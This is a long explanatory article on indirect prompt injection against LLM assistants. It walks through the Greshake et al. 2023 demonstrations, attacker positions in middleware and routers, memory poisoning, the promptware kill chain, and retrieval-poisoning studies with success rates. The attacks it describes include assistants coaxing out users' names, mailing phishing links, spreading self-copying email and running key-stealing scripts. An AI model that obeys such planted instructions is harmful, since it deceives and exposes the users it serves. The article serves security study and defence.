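# Indirect prompt injection through compromised middleware and retrieval components in LLM-integrated applications

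## How outside text comes to steer a language model

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications that use a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The attacker puts an instruction in something the application will later read for an innocent user, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, rather than typing it to the model. The model may then carry out the instruction as though the user had given it. Security researchers call the planted text the payload. They use the term "LLM-integrated application" for software that connects an LLM to search, email, files or other tools, including office assistants and coding tools.

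The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when developers were already pasting their own instructions and other people's text into a single prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". The attack has become more serious as applications have gained abilities beyond chat, because a model that can send mail or run commands can act on the attacker's behalf as well as give a bad answer.

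### One request, from question to action

When a user asks an assistant that summarises email which messages need a reply today, the application has already prepared a message from the developer explaining what the assistant is for and a list of the tools it can use, each with a short description and the syntax for calling it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of such messages, each with a role that records where it came from. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever built the application, "user" messages from the person asking, "assistant" messages from the model and "tool" messages from some other program. The application, not the model, sets each message's role.

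The model has not yet read any mail, so its first output is probably a tool call, a structured request that the application run a function, in this case one that fetches the morning's messages. The application runs the function, appends the result to the conversation under the role "tool", and calls the model again with the whole conversation so far. This loop can repeat many times before the model marks its turn as finished. A model that repeatedly calls tools, reads their results and decides the next step is called an agent, and the email assistant is a simple example.

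An inbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, too many to give a model at once, so a retrieval component selects the ones that seem relevant to the question. Looking up passages in a document collection when a question is asked and using them to answer it is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out that RAG applications assemble the model's context at run time from outside sources, depending on the query. The developer and the user may therefore not have read the text the model receives.

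The assistant may also load persistent state, which is anything it stored in an earlier session, such as memories, notes, instruction files, or skills. For example, it might have a note to always put mail from the user's accountant first. The user may have forgotten that this note exists.

All of this goes into the context window, which combines text from all sources into the single stretch that the model reads before it answers. The model then writes its summary or another tool call, perhaps to archive a newsletter or send a reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* names sending an email and deleting a file as actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

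Such a system has many components between the user and the model. Middleware is software that passes text between the user, model, tools and storage. Examples include the connector that fetches email, the manager that stores and loads memories, and the service that forwards requests to the company running the model. Each handles text that the model will treat as information about the world, or text that the application will treat as the model's answer.

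### Why the labels do not hold

Programmers work with a list of messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly available models, explains that a template joins the messages into this sequence and inserts control tokens, which mark where each message begins and whose it is. These markers mean something to the model only because its training data contained them. The guide describes two chat models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If a developer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue writing the user's message.

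*Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of Hugging Face's guide, states that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles" and that any string can serve as a role. A model that has learned to follow text labelled "system" will therefore usually follow it, but the label can't enforce this.

Developers try to teach models which instructions to follow. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own fixed rules at the top, then system, developer and user messages. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one way to train this behavior. Researchers built simple conversations in which a higher-ranking message sets a rule and a lower-ranking one is designed to make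 the model break it. A short script checks the reply, and the model receives a reward for keeping the rule.

A version of GPT-5 Mini trained this way scored 0.95 out of 1 on conflicts between developer and user, up from 0.83, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. It also got better at resisting instructions planted in tool outputs. These gains are useful, but the training makes correct behavior more likely without guaranteeing it. An operating system that kept one program out of another's memory 95% of the time would not count as secure, since an attacker can try again.

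Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how language models represent role labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then gave the model text that reads like a user's message but sits inside tool tags. The classifier put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88%, depending on the model, whereas it should have been near zero if the tags alone determined how the model represents roles.

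A classifier of this kind detects a correlate of what the model does, so it could not prove on its own that the model "thinks" the user is speaking. The evidence is stronger because the measure also predicts behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Operating systems solved a similar problem by separating code from data in memory. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts, a program can execute the memory that holds code but not write to it, and can write to the memory that holds data but not execute it, so text from outside cannot run, whatever it contains. Current language models have no equivalent separation, according to *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building one into the model's architecture. Delimiters and role labels are good practice, but *A Lifecycle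 and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, the decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over. Parameterised queries keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database engine cannot run that text as a command. A language model does not allow this separation, because it only predicts the next token. David C therefore argues that prompt injection may never be eliminated to the extent that SQL injection has been, and that developers would do better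 to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can talk into misusing them.

A further difficulty, which better architecture would not remove, is that users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in outside text. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which should normally follow the instruction files in the project it is working on. Likewise, a user who tells the email assistant to do whatever a colleague's message asks about the meeting room has given that message some authority. A barrier that blocked every instruction in every email would prevent the assistant from carrying out the request. So the application has to know which outside text the user meant it to obey, and for what purpose, which depends on the user's intentions as much as on memory layout. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists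 even a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data among its open research problems.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the malicious instruction, as when a user tries to talk the email assistant out of its developer's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in content that the application fetches while serving an innocent user. Under NIST's distinction, the direct attacker is the system's main user and needs only the ability to send it queries, while the indirect attacker needs control over a resource that the model will take in, such as a document or web page. Direct attacks are mostly a problem for the developer, while indirect attacks tend to harm the user the assistant is serving.

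Pasted text falls between direct and indirect injection. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues, without noticing a postscript that contains an unrelated instruction involving the user's private mail. The user supplied the text and the application fetched nothing, but the user is not the attacker, so for defence the case belongs with indirect injection. OpenAI recommends that the model write the summary, mention the odd request and not act on it unless the user confirms.

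Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection, by his definition, is an attack on an application and must involve joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. NIST classifies jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack, and an injected payload can also use jailbreaking techniques.

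Willison's distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection is still the more useful one here. A jailbreaker wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, while an injected instruction may be for an ordinary task that is part of the assistant's job, such as forwarding an email. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop it from carrying out an ordinary request from the wrong person.

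### Where the attacker stands

Suppose a supplier wants its payment reminder to appear at the top of the user's morning summary, marked urgent, although nothing is due for weeks. The supplier could do this from several positions in the system. The user would see the same misleading summary each time, which may be why discussions of the subject often don't distinguish between these positions.

The simplest way to steer a language model with outside text is to send an email. Along with a reminder, the message contains a sentence telling the assistant how to rank it. The connector fetches the message unaltered, and the retrieval component selects it because it is relevant. No component is compromised, and each does what its developer intended. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) sorts instructions planted on the web by origin and finds that they can come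 from a site's operator, an outside contributor or a commenter.

An attacker can redirect an agent without breaking into anything. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this with sellers who could write only the text attached to their own product. The sellers could not alter the agent's instructions, tools, permissions or retrieval, and they knew nothing about the user. With GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the user, planted instructions raised the share of cases in which the simulated user approved the product in all 18 combinations tested. The average rise was 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three simulated environments. No real customers took part, so the figures are a poor guide to how often people would agree.

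If the supplier's email is harmless but the attacker controls the connector that fetches it, the connector can insert the same sentence. It can also change the due date to today, or drop the other messages so that the reminder comes first. Only the inserted sentence is prompt injection in the strict sense. With a false date, the model processes its input correctly but the input is wrong, so training it to ignore stray instructions would not help. Checking the sender's identity would not help either, because the tampering happens after the email arrives.

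An attacker who controls a component can also get text placed in a more trusted role. Hostile text in an email reaches the model as tool output, which a well-trained model has learned to distrust. But tool descriptions sit in a system or developer message, so whoever writes one may be writing into a part of the context that the model ranks above the user. A compromised component that assembles the whole request could put the attacker's text under any role, and the model could then obey that text while following its instruction hierarchy perfectly.

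The remaining position is after the model, on the return path. The emails arrive intact and the model summarizes them accurately, but a component edits the summary before the user sees it. An API router, which forwards requests and responses between an application and the model's provider, is well placed to do this because it can read both. It could also alter a tool call, causing the application to run a command the model never wrote. Even a model immune to every injection would offer no protection, because this attack doesn't involve deceiving the model. Any check has to work on the response itself, for instance by comparing what the provider sent with what the application received. NIST describes a related risk under output handling, warning about applications that turn a model's output into commands and run them without human supervision, but it is concerned with output that an attacker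 has induced the model to produce.

Over several turns these positions can merge, because an agent's output goes back into its context. OpenAI notes that developers can send the model "assistant" messages that the model did not generate. An edited summary can return on the next call as one of these messages, and the model will probably build on it as its own earlier output. If the assistant then saves a note that this supplier's reminders are always urgent, the false entry will load in later sessions even after the user has stopped using the router. Getting attacker-chosen content into storage this way is called persistent state poisoning, or memory poisoning when the store is the assistant's memory.

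## The 2023 demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues studied how much harm an attacker could do from the weakest of these positions, where the attacker can write text that an application will later read but has no access to the model, the application or anything between them. Their payloads made assistants coax a user into giving their name, recommend phishing pages, send a hostile email to everyone in an address book, and carry an injection from one session into the next through stored memory.

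On 23 February, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) reported six demonstrations in *More than you've asked for*. Five used a mock application built around text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, and one used the coding tool GitHub Copilot. The abstract still mentioned only synthetic applications when the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted it on his blog on 7 March, in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). The researchers later added GPT-4 and Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, and retitled the paper *Not what you've signed up for*. Willison, in *Compromising LLMs* (2023), called it the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen. Greshake and colleagues presented it that November at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. The first version is still worth reading beside the last because text-davinci-003 failed at several things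 that GPT-4 managed.

### Ways in and kinds of harm

The paper lists four ways to deliver a payload. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and waits for an application to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the target, for example by email. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks people into entering the payload themselves, for example by slipping it into a passage they copy from a website. In hidden delivery, the attacker conceals the payload, for example by putting it in an image, encoding it, or planting a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

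Hidden delivery overlaps with the other methods on this list, since a concealed payload still has to arrive by one of them. Passive delivery depends heavily on chance because the retrieval component may never select the attacker's page. Later studies of poisoned document collections have measured how often retrieval components select the attacker's documents.

For the harms, the researchers adapted an existing taxonomy of cyber threats. They chose to classify threats rather than techniques, expecting techniques to change as models improved. Their six classes are:

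- **Information gathering:** getting personal data, credentials or chat contents out of the user or the user's files.
- **Fraud:** using the assistant to deceive the user, for instance with a phishing link.
- **Intrusion:** gaining control of the assistant, or of systems it connects to, possibly for a long time.
- **Malware:** spreading links to harmful software, or spreading the payload itself.
- **Manipulated content:** giving the user false, slanted or selectively incomplete answers.
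- **Availability:** making the assistant slow or useless, or blocking one of its tools.

These classes overlap. Fraud is an attacker's goal, while intrusion is mostly a means to another goal, so a payload that stays in memory and shows the user phishing links belongs to both.

### The systems they tested

The mock application was a chat program with tools for searching the web, viewing the user's current page, fetching a URL, reading and sending email, reading an address book, and saving notes to a simple memory. Each tool returned content that the researchers had prepared, and none interacted with a real system. The researchers ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it always pick the most probable next token, so that others could reproduce the results.

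In the GPT-4 version of the mock application, the developer's message told the model to avoid prompt injections, but this did not stop the attacks in the published transcripts. The application also passed tool results to the model as system messages, so a hostile email had the same label as the developer's instructions. OpenAI's current ranking of instruction sources gives tool output no authority by default. Some of the application's weakness may therefore have come from its design rather than from GPT-4.

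Bing Chat is better evidence on this point, because Microsoft built it and the researchers could not see inside it. It ran on GPT-4, and in the Edge browser's sidebar, users could let it read the page they had open. The researchers put payloads in invisible comments on pages stored on their own computer, then opened the pages and chatted. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed similar text in a page. Microsoft seems to have filtered what users typed without checking what the model read.

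In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Greshake said that an injection stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the poisoned page. Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge.

### Stolen names and self-copying mail

In the information-gathering test, a researcher played a user who asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans and what work they did. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" online community. The link's address contained the name in scrambled form, so clicking it could send the name to the attacker. The payload instructed Bing Chat to persuade the user but specified no topic or technique, and Bing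 Chat came up with the small talk and flattery based on the conversation.

The February version reported much less success with the same attack on text-davinci-003. That model often failed to ask for the name, or got it and did not pass it on. The two systems differed in more than the model, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the researchers' prediction that a model better at following instructions would also be better at following an attacker's instructions.

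The fraud and malware tests on Bing Chat had similar results. Given a payload about a gift card, Bing Chat added on its own that the offer would expire soon. When it was given only a link to promote, it called the link an urgent browser security update.

The email test used the GPT-4 mock application. The user asked the assistant to check for new mail, and the only new message contained instructions to send copies of itself to every contact. The model read the address book and sent the message to all three people in it, including its original sender. The model then told the user that it had followed the instructions in the email.

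The researchers compare this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The transcript covers only the first hop. For the chain to continue, a second assistant would have to open the message and have its own access to mail and contacts. The user would also have learned of the attack straight away, but only after the mail had gone out.

### Remote control and persistence

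The remote-control test starts with a model already compromised by a payload with instructions to check an address on the attacker's server for new commands before handling each request. When the user asks for a summary of the current web page, the model visits the server first and finds an order to talk like a pirate. It then fetches the page, which is about birds, and summarises it correctly in pirate dialect.

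The accent is a harmless marker that makes the compromise easy to see. More importantly, the attacker can now change the assistant's behaviour by editing a file, without having to reach the user again. In February the researchers had struggled to get text-davinci-003 to keep this up over several turns.

The persistence test gave the GPT-4 application a key-value store, a memory in which the model saves a piece of text under a label and can later ask for it by that label. It ran as follows:

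1. The first session again begins with a compromised model. The injection makes it issue a tool call that saves a note about the last conversation. The note has two parts: an order to use a pirate accent in all circumstances, and a true statement that the conversation was about birds.
2. The application stores the note and confirms that it has done so.
3. The researchers delete the session and start a new one. The context window now holds no trace of the attack, and the assistant behaves as it did before the injection.
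4. The user asks whether the assistant can read the last conversation from memory. This is an innocent question, and the model responds with a tool call that reads the note.
5. The application returns the note, once more as a system message. The model replies, in a pirate accent, that the last conversation was about birds.

The second session involves no new attack. The user asks a reasonable question, the memory returns exactly what the model had saved, and the answer is correct. Starting a new chat, the obvious response when an assistant behaves strangely, only postpones the problem here. The researchers point out that the stored text could have been a larger payload.

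The test is weak evidence because it consists of one transcript and starts from a compromised model, so it does not show whether an ordinary web page could have made the model write the note. The user also had to ask the model to retrieve the note. That request is less necessary now because products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can add saved memories to later conversations without being asked. Some of the same researchers studied memory poisoning again in 2026.

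### Bad answers, broken searches and a weak result on code

The tests of manipulated content targeted Bing Chat's main job of searching and summarising. One payload was an instruction to hide anything published by the *New York Times*. When the user asked about the newspaper directly, Bing Chat replied that the paper had lost its credibility, searched for support, and cited an irrelevant article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. In another test, it denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

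A third payload contained a description of the user as either a liberal or a conservative and an instruction to give answers the user would agree with, but it mentioned no political issues. When asked about Donald Trump's handling of COVID-19, Bing Chat condemned it for one persona and praised it for the other, listing news sites as sources both times.

The researchers could not always tell where the errors came from. Bing Chat summarised one article wrongly during the Einstein test but correctly in a clean session. The payload may have caused the error directly, or the model may have been continuing from its own earlier false statements, which were already in its context.

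To disrupt search, Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat replace the letters in its search queries with look-alike characters. The query looked normal to the user, but the search engine returned irrelevant pages. Bing Chat sometimes made up an answer to the original question anyway and cited one of those pages. A payload that told the chatbot to do long background tasks often made it time out before answering. Simply telling Bing Chat not to search often worked, but not consistently.

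The attack on GitHub Copilot was less successful. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and it builds its context partly from other files open in the editor. The researchers put a payload in a comment in one file and got Copilot to change its suggestion in another. This worked in small examples, but the payload was significantly less effective when they embedded it in a larger application. They could not find out why, because Copilot's method of choosing snippets for its context was proprietary.

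They also conceded that anyone who can get a developer to import a package can already run code on the developer's machine. The payload's advantage was that it sat in a comment, which automated tests would not detect. Coding tools became a much more attractive target once they could run commands themselves. These tools account for seven of the 21 attacks from 2025 and early 2026 surveyed in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026).

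The researchers also tested two ways of hiding the payload. In the February version, they placed a 34-token instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article about Einstein. The instruction took up under 2% of the 1,865-token context window, but it made the model fetch a second, longer payload. They later repeated this test with GPT-4 but kept it inside the mock application, since testing it on Bing Chat would have meant planting a payload on the public web. They did test the second method, an encoded payload, on Bing Chat, which decoded it and complied. A filter looking for suspicious phrases would probably have found only random-looking characters.

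### How far the evidence goes

Greshake and colleagues report no attack success rates. They explain that a rate would depend on what users happen to ask and on how convincing the assistant is over a whole conversation, and they left that measurement to others. They do report that the payloads were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show this.

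Temperature 0 makes the mock results repeatable, so running the same test a hundred times would add little information beyond the first run. A transcript shows that an attack can work with one particular email and question, but not how often it would still work if either changed. The researchers could not control Bing Chat's settings, and they warned that exact reproduction would be difficult.

Greshake and colleagues planted nothing in public, so they also never tested whether a search engine would find a poisoned page and pass it to the model. They thought it would, citing reports of people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages. They also didn't test whether the chatbot could persuade an unsuspecting user, since the "journalist" was a researcher who knew what was going on. They acknowledge that some of the chatbot's attempts at deception were blatant.

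The group disclosed its findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, although it said it was a grey area whether this was a new vulnerability, because everyone knew prompts could steer these models. It then published the demonstrations and the payloads. It argued that a decade of research on attacks against machine learning gave little hope of a clean fix, so users were better off knowing about the problem.

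The products were already changing. In *Bing Chat*, published on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a different data leak, which he reported to Microsoft on 8 April 2023. Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had applied a fix. As far as he could tell, the fix worked at least partly by limiting the sites from which Bing Chat could load images. This closed off a route for the stolen data but would not have stopped the model from following instructions on the page.

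Companies have since replaced the models and products in these tests, and developers have tried many defences, so the paper doesn't show how vulnerable current assistants are. It is still good evidence that this kind of attack exists and takes little skill.

### Is reading a web page like running a program?

The paper's boldest claim is that processing untrusted retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. Arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program they choose on someone else's machine, is among the most serious security flaws.

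Some of the demonstrations did resemble computer programs. The hostile email instructed the model to read a list, repeat an action for every entry and copy the original message. The remote-control payload was in effect a loop that included a download step.

But payloads are less reliable than programs. Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with attacks on databases, script interpreters and operating system shells, and they class only prompt injection's outcome as non-deterministic. In the Copilot demonstration, for example, the same comment worked in a small file but mostly failed in a large one.

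An injected instruction is also limited to what the application can do. The email payload could send mail because the mock application had a mail tool. In a chatbot without tools, it would have produced only some odd text. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. That may be very little for a summariser, but for an agent with a command line it includes running any program, which makes the researchers' phrase literally true.

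The analogy understates the problem in one respect. A programmer has to spell out every step, whereas the payload in the journalist test stated a goal and Bing Chat generated the conversation, so an attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the user will say.

The analogy is most misleading about remedies, because the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parser can distinguish an SQL command from a value, but natural language has no grammar that marks some sentences as instructions and others as information.

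*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. The proof leaves room for improved defenses and new architectures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even a working separation would not keep false data out of the arguments of a tool call.

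### From threats to stages

Three years later, a group that included Schneier reorganised this material around the order of events in an attack. In January 2026 Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argued that attacks on LLM applications amount to a distinct class of malware, "promptware", with its own kill chain. A kill chain is a security term for the steps an attacker goes through, and its appeal to defenders is that breaking any necessary step can stop the attack. The first version had five stages. The February version, by Brodt and colleagues, added reconnaissance and command and control. Most of the seven have a counterpart in the 2023 paper:

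| Stage | What happens | Closest 2023 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context window | A payload in a web page or email |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its restrictions (jailbreaking) | Bing Chat payloads adapted from jailbreaks |
| Reconnaissance | The payload uses the model to find out what data and tools are within reach | None |
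| Persistence | The payload survives into later sessions | The pirate accent saved in memory |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders | Remote control through a server |
| Lateral movement | The payload spreads to other users, applications or devices | The email that copied itself to contacts |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The journalist's name, phishing links, useless searches |

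This separates means from ends. Remote control and persistence, which the 2023 taxonomy grouped under intrusion, become separate stages. Fraud, information gathering, manipulated content and availability all fall in the last stage, as possible goals of an attacker.

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the stages to a later attack on Google Assistant. The payload arrived in the title of a calendar invitation and stayed in the user's calendar. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the payload got the assistant to open Zoom, which streamed video of the user. The term "prompt injection" describes only how this attack began. They argue that defenders should assume the first stage will succeed and concentrate on interrupting the later ones.

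Brodt and colleagues also divide persistence into two kinds. A payload in an old email or document returns only if the application retrieves it, while one in the assistant's long-term memory loads into every conversation. The 2023 test falls between the two because its payload was in the assistant's memory but did nothing until the user asked for it.

They use the stages to argue that attacks have become more elaborate. Of the 36 incidents and studies they examined, none of the three from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 and early 2026. (These add up to 22, though the paper's abstract gives the total as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15.)

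The starting point of that trend is doubtful. Brodt and colleagues code *Not what you've signed up for* as a three-stage attack and state that no 2023 incident demonstrated persistence, command and control or lateral movement. *Not what you've signed up for* had demonstrated all three in its mock application. Brodt and colleagues also list research on generic email assistants and multi-agent systems, and they credit that research with lateral movement, so a restriction to real products would not explain the omission. The change seems to be in where the attacks work. In October 2024, a demonstration against ChatGPT stored an instruction in its memory to keep fetching new commands from the web, combining in a commercial product two techniques that Greshake and colleagues had tried separately in a mock-up.

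The stages are also less fixed than the word "chain" suggests. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip or merge them. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks an attack into components that can each match several stages, and a stage can match several components, in no fixed order. *SoK* (2026) returns to classifying attacks by technique, which Greshake and colleagues had decided against, and has to leave out both reconnaissance and command and control.

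## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

Greshake and colleagues gave their assistants the pages and emails containing the payload directly, so they did not test whether a search would have retrieved them. This matters to an attacker who plants a document in a large collection, because the assistant reads only a few passages per question and the planted one must compete with the rest of the collection to be selected.

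### How a passage reaches the context window

*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) reviewed three popular toolkits for building RAG applications and found nearly the same steps in each. The application first splits every document into chunks, because a whole report would fill the context window with irrelevant text. A typical chunk has 1,000 characters and shares 200 of them with the next chunk, so a sentence cut off in one may appear whole in the other.

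An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the application turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. If each vector had only two numbers, such as (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top would be 24 and the bottom 5 × 5 = 25, for a similarity of 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1 and measure only resemblance, so a false passage on the right subject can score as high as a true one.

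The application gives the model the k highest-scoring chunks, with k often around five. Some applications retrieve a longer list first and rerank it with a slower, more accurate model. Others use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. Some assistants search their stored memories in a similar way.

A planted text therefore has to do two things. It has to score high enough to get into the top k, since the model can't react to text it never receives. Once there, it has to change what the model writes or does, even though the model is also reading the user's question and the other chunks. For a single planted text:

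P(attack succeeds) = P(retrieved) × P(effect, given that it was retrieved)

A payload succeeds only if the application retrieves it and the model then follows it. If one of these steps always happens and the other happens one time in fifty, the payload succeeds 2% of the time.

Consider again the supplier who wants its payment reminder at the top of the user's summary. The user asks which bills are due this week, and the application retrieves the top three emails. With invented scores, the search might come out like this:

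| Email | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Accountant's list of this week's bills | 0.81 |
| Printer's invoice, due Thursday | 0.77 |
| Landlord's rent reminder | 0.70 |
| Supplier's planted email | 0.66 |
| Newsletter about invoicing software | 0.52 |

The planted email comes fourth, so the model never receives it. If it resembled the question more closely and scored 0.73, it would take third place and push out the rent reminder, so the user would lose a true answer and get a misleading one. But if the inbox also held an electricity bill scoring 0.75, the planted email would be back in fourth place. To be retrieved, the planted email must outscore the third-best genuine email, and the supplier doesn't know that score.

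### One planted text per question

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested both steps with ordinary questions. They used 11 public collections that researchers use to compare search systems. The collections cover subjects such as finance, medicine and fact checking, and hold from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 questions, planted one text per question and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

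The payload was an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question. The retriever never returned the payload on its own in any collection. After the researchers added a short text solely to raise the similarity score, the retriever returned it nearly every time in seven of the collections. Retrieval was lower for MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (debating arguments), typically above 80% and sometimes above 90%. The abstract's "near-100% retrieval" across all 11 collections therefore slightly overstates the results.

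The attack's success depended on how well the honest documents matched the question, as in the example of the electricity bill. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In the medical collection NFCorpus, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, the corresponding figure averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. A rarely discussed subject is thus easier to poison than one the collection already covers well.

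The attacker needed a particular question in mind and the ability to send text to the embedding model, but did not need to see the collection or the model's internals. The attack cost about 21 cents per question with OpenAI's embedding model. It could fail if the attacker guessed the wrong model. Texts prepared with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family were retrieved only 10% of the time when the application used OpenAI's.

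Chang and colleagues passed the retrieved text to 11 openly available language models to measure its effect. The single planted text made most of the models answer "Yes" to nearly every question in nearly every collection. Larger models were no safer, and models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

They then tested email, using one user's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of real company mail. They generated ten questions that this user might often ask and planted one email per question. The assistant could search and send mail, read the contact list and run Python code. In a second version, several agents divided this work. The researchers repeated each test five times. They tried two kinds of planted email, and the table gives results for the one that was generally more effective. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system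 did what the attacker wanted.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent sends mail with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| One agent sends mail that contains the payload's copying instructions | 18% | 64% |
| One agent sends a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs a script that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
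| Several agents together run such a script | 80% | 36% |

The single-agent assistant retrieved the planted email in at least 98% of cases for every goal, so the differences between those rows come almost entirely from how the model responded to the email. GPT-4o nearly always mailed the phishing link to everyone and almost never ran the script. Chang and colleagues describe it as cautious about openly harmful text but willing to complete routine email work.

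That caution disappeared when several agents shared the job. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code accepted a request from another agent without having seen the planted email or the user's question. They also adapted the payload to the multi-agent system, so the division of labour may not explain the whole jump from 2% to 80%. All these percentages are rough because they come from only ten questions and five repeats. The abstract reports key theft at "over 80%", but the highest result was 80%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

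Chang and colleagues tried three defences at the search stage:

- **Rewording the question before searching** lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points in most collections. The loss vanished once the attacker prepared for several wordings.
- **Filtering out unnatural text** looked promising, because a language model found the planted texts harder to predict than honest ones. An attacker who knew about the filter could reverse this, making planted texts look more natural than the real documents.
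- **Blanking out random words** made almost no difference.

They did not test reranking or hybrid search, and they list this among the study's limitations.

### Did earlier studies take retrieval for granted?

Chang and colleagues argue that most earlier work on indirect injection did not test whether a system would retrieve the payload. Researchers would, for example, put the payload in the user's latest email and then have the user ask about that email, so the test showed only what happens after retrieval.

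In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 18 different models access to a command line and to a document containing a hidden instruction to run malware. When a user asked an ordinary question about the agents' documents, 15 of the 18 ran the malware and also answered the question correctly, so the user would have noticed nothing.

However, the researchers kept the whole payload inside one chunk to make retrieval more likely and left how to get it retrieved to other work, so their result measures the effect of a payload that the agent has already found. The 83% is also a share of models rather than of attempts. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once across six wordings of the payload, with up to three runs of each. The most effective wording had a success rate of 78%.

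The argument is weaker against research on false information. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025, first released in 2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues named the two requirements from the start, calling them the "retrieval condition" and the "generation condition". They planted five false passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, 96% of the passages the application retrieved were planted, and Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

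They also tested texts that met only one of the conditions. Texts written purely to be retrieved filled the top five results but produced the attacker's answer in 3% of cases. Texts written purely to force an answer were never retrieved, and their success rate was 2%.

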